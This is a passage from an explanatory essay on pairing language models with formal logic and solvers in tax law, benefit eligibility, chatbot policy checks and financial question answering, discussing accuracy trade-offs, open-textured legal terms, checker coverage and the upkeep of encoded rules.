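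This work raises one of the open questions in Stanford Law School's *Overcoming the Reasoning and Reliability Limitations of LLMs*, which makes the case for combining language models with formal logic in law, contracts and compliance. The question is whether such systems can reason about truly new domains or need people to build the symbolic part for each one. For statutes, much of that work is needed only once per rule, and thousands of cases can then use the result.

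Sharing checked rules changes the break-even point. In the earlier example, translating 20 sentences at 99% accuracy each gave the pipeline 82% accuracy overall and a break-even point near 10 steps. If lawyers have already checked 15 of those sentences as rules, the model has to translate only five facts. The pipeline's accuracy then rises to 95%, and it is more reliable than learned generation for conclusions that take three or more steps. But if the facts come from messy letters and the model gets each one right only 95% of the time, the pipeline's accuracy falls to 77% and the break-even point rises to about 13 steps. Dana's eligibility takes six steps, so the pipeline would be more reliable for her case at 99% accuracy per fact, but not at 95%.

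### Tax cases with and without a solver

Tax law is the usual subject for experiments because it involves many calculations and has definite answers. In 2020, Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme published a set of short cases under simplified sections of US tax law. Their handwritten Prolog program solved every case, while the language models of the time did poorly. The comparison favored the program, because people had already translated both the statutes and the facts into Prolog, but it showed that deriving the answers was not the obstacle.

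Three years later the same team gave the cases to GPT-3. It beat the earlier models but recalled the real statutes imperfectly. It also did badly on simple questions about made-up statutes, which it could not have seen in training. Newer models follow unfamiliar rules far better, though familiar words can still cause errors.

The closest thing to a direct test is *Enabling Equitable Access to Trustworthy Financial Reasoning* (2025), in which Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme combined language models with a symbolic solver on the same tax cases. Performance improved greatly when the statutes were already in logical form and the model could consult similar cases that had already been translated into that form. The paper also calculates the cost of mistakes from the real penalties for tax errors, and estimates that such a system would cost well below what Americans spend on average to file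 their taxes. Cost is a better measure than accuracy for this purpose because accuracy treats a $10 error the same as a $10,000 error.

These results fit the pattern from the logic puzzles, provided someone has already done the difficult translation. In the tests described earlier on tax rules and on Texas traffic and wildlife law, models also had to translate the law, and they had the most trouble with long calculations, exceptions and nested conditions, all of which are common in tax codes.

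### Words that need a judgement

Even careful programming can't define one condition in the clause about late reports, "reasonable excuse". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way general words have clear cases and a doubtful margin. His example was a rule banning vehicles from a park. It clearly covers a car, but its wording doesn't settle whether it covers a bicycle or a toy car. "Reasonable excuse" has a particularly wide margin. A month in intensive care surely qualifies and forgetting surely doesn't, but people will disagree about a claimant who misread a confusing letter.

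A programmer can leave ReasonableExcuse(x) as an input that an official sets to true or false. The solver then derives that Dana owes $50 unless there was a reasonable excuse, so the official knows exactly what is left to decide. The derivation is still sound, but it takes the most disputed part of the case as a premise.

Another option is to replace the word with a test, such as at least seven days in hospital. The program can then decide every case, but it no longer applies the same law. Under that test, a claimant whose child died that week would have to pay. A longer list of accepted excuses would do less damage if the program used it only to grant excuses and sent every other case to an official.

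A language model can also make the judgement by reading the claimant's letter, comparing it with past decisions and giving reasons. This is the part of the case where learned generation can help most. But there may be no agreed answer to score the model against. If two experienced officials agree on 80% of excuses, a model that agrees with one of them on 80% may be as good as a colleague, or it may make mistakes in the other 20% that neither official would make. The model also has no authority to decide. The legislature left the word open for officials to apply and for courts to review, and a city that lets a model or a programmer settle its meaning has handed over that power, perhaps without noticing.

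### Checking a chatbot against a policy

Companies often want a chatbot to answer customers in ordinary language without contradicting the company's own rules. Amazon sells a service for this, called Automated Reasoning checks. The chatbot still generates the answer, and a solver compares it with the policy afterwards. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model reads the policy document and proposes variables, such as a customer's income, and rules that connect them. Akinfaderin and Subramanian (2025), in *VERAFI*, explain that each rule has a version in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers, and another in plain English.
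2. Someone who knows the policy reviews the rules, tries them on sample questions and corrects them.
3. A customer asks a question, and the chatbot drafts an answer.
4. A language model translates the question and the answer into logic. What the customer reports becomes a set of premises, and what the chatbot asserts becomes a claim.
5. A solver tests whether the claim follows from the rules and the premises.

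With Dana's heating allowance as the policy, the possible findings look like this.

| What the customer reports | Chatbot's answer | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Retired, low income, lives in the city | "You qualify" | Valid: the claim follows |
| Retired, low income, lives in the city | "You don't qualify" | Invalid: the opposite follows |
| Retired, lives in the city | "You qualify" | Satisfiable: neither follows |
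| Income of $12,000 in one sentence and $30,000 in another | Any | Impossible: the premises conflict |

The third finding is often the most useful, since it means the chatbot should have asked about income. It also shows how a policy can be incomplete. The two rules in Dana's case give conditions for qualifying, but neither excludes anyone. If the chatbot told a rich homeowner "You qualify", the solver would return "satisfiable" rather than "invalid", because nothing in the rules contradicts the answer. The policy needs another rule saying that only priority cases who live in the city are eligible. Human readers usually assume that "only", but a model that translates the document sentence by sentence may leave it out.

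Amazon advertises "up to 99% verification accuracy" for the service, a figure that is easy to misread. Bayless and colleagues at Amazon (2025) report soundness above 99% for the method, meaning the check almost never marks an invalid statement as valid. To achieve this, the system translates the same text several times and compares the results, so an ambiguous sentence tends to produce a warning instead of a verdict.

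A check could hold back half of the chatbot's right answers and still score above 99%, because soundness of this kind doesn't measure coverage. The figure also takes the written policy as the standard, so if the policy document is out of date, a "valid" answer can be wrong, and testing against the same document will not reveal the error.

### Rules in a prompt and checks on an answer

Akinfaderin and Subramanian used Amazon's tool differently for VERAFI, a system that answers questions about company accounts. They translated accounting rules into more than 80 formal statements, but put the rules into the language model's prompt instead of using a solver to check the answer. The paper's algorithm and sample prompt use only the plain-English version of each rule, so the formal version may not reach the model.

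| System | Factually correct |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 with retrieved documents | 52.4% |
| The same with calculator, Python and web search | 90.4% |
| The same with accounting rules in the prompt | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came before the rules were added. The tools made the arithmetic exact, and web search could supply missing documents, which probably mattered a lot because the system's own search found only two-thirds of the relevant passages. The experiment doesn't separate these effects. The last step added 4.3 points, but the test seems too small for that gain to mean much. The reported recall scores are all multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions, so 4.3 points would be roughly one question. Another Claude model did the grading.

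VERAFI's results therefore support using exact calculation in finance, but they are not evidence for symbolic derivation, because the model can still break a rule in its prompt.

*FinVerify* (2026) tests a checker that accepts a finished answer, rejects it or abstains. The table compares its results on five sets of financial questions with those of a language model acting as judge. "Accepted" is the share of all questions whose answers were accepted, and "right" is the share of accepted answers that were correct.

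| Questions | Right with no check | FinVerify: accepted | FinVerify: right | Model judge: accepted | Model judge: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 46.8% | 25% | 76.7% | 77% | 56.4% |
| FinanceBench-67 | 67.2% | 49% | 87.9% | 49% | 69.7% |
| FinQA | 83.9% | 74% | 89.0% | 29% | 85.2% |
| TAT-QA | 90.9% | 91% | 92.1% | 36% | 93.1% |
| XBRLFiling | 83.9% | 81% | 99.8% | 43% | 98.4% |

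The comparison is cleanest on FinanceBench-67, because each checker accepted 33 of the 67 answers. Of the answers FinVerify accepted, 29 were correct, compared with 23 for the model judge. On TAT-QA, FinVerify added almost nothing, because it rejected 13 correct answers and only four wrong ones.

FinVerify's best result was on XBRLFiling, where it let through one wrong answer, compared with the 96 an unchecked system would have released. XBRL is a format in which companies label each figure in their accounts, so that a program can tell revenue from profit without reading the surrounding text. On Agent Finance Reasoning, FinVerify accepted only 90 answers, and 21 of them were wrong. The sets also differ in difficulty, but one would expect this contrast if checking works best when someone has already labelled the facts unambiguously.

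*FinVerify* reports 81.2% coverage for Agent Finance Reasoning, but that figure counts rejected answers as well as accepted ones. A user who sees only accepted answers would get an answer to a quarter of the questions. The checker withheld 98 of the 167 right answers in that set.

### Where the errors enter

A wrong decision under written rules can come from the rules, the facts taken from the file or the derivation. With a solver, an official can find out which by entering Dana's facts by hand and running the program again. If the answer changes, the model misread the file. If it stays wrong, the fault is almost certainly in the rules. End-to-end generation mixes the rules, facts and derivation in one text.

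One of VERAFI's rules could be wrong for some questions. It defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets, but many analysts divide by total assets at the end of the year. For a company that earned $10 million while its assets grew from $80 million to $120 million, the first definition gives 10% and the second 8.3%. Both calculations are exact, and the reader can only tell which definition is wanted from the question or the company's report.

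Translating facts into a formal vocabulary can also lose information. DXplain records a laboratory value only as high, normal or low, and the researchers entered values within 5% of the normal limits as normal. This keeps trivial abnormalities from distorting the ranking, but the program then has no record of a slightly raised value that a doctor would have noticed.

Errors in rules also spread differently from errors in facts, because a faulty rule repeats the same mistake in every case it affects. Suppose a city decides 1,000 applications, the model misreads the income in 2% of them, and one faulty rule affects the 8% of applicants who are retired homeowners. The misreadings produce 20 scattered mistakes, while the rule produces 80 identical ones, which is worse for retired homeowners but easier to find. A random check of 50 files has a 98% chance of including at least one of the 80, and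 correcting the rule fixes them all. The same check has a 64% chance of including at least one of the 20 misreadings, and correcting that one leaves the other 19 in place.

### Keeping the rules current

Explicit rules need maintenance for as long as people rely on them. Feldman and colleagues say one advantage of language models is that developers can update them automatically instead of by manual curation. DXplain's missing protein is an example of the gaps that curators have to find. With thousands of findings and thousands of diseases, a missing link between a finding and a disease can go unnoticed for decades, until a patient has both.

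Programmers don't control when laws change, and old versions stay in use. If the income limit for a heating allowance rises from $15,000 to $15,600 in January, an appeal about the previous November still needs the old limit. Each rule needs a start date and an end date, and the program has to pick the version that applied at the time. A change to a shared definition is harder to handle. If a city redefines "household", every rule that uses the word may give different results, including rules that nobody meant to change.

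Formal rules do make such effects easier to find. A solver can search for an applicant whose outcome differs between the old and new versions, just as it compares two translations of one rule. If the first case it finds is a widow who loses the allowance because her adult son moved in, the city can decide before the rule takes effect whether it intended that result. A language model can be given the new regulation in its prompt without reprogramming, but the only way to find out how its answers have changed is to run many test cases, and a case that nobody thought of stays untested.

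Language models can now draft the formal version of an amendment in minutes, but someone who knows the law still has to review it. The review costs little per claim if the rule decides thousands of similar claims a year. But reviewing the formal version of a contract clause that a company will apply twice may cost more than having a lawyer read the clause both times.
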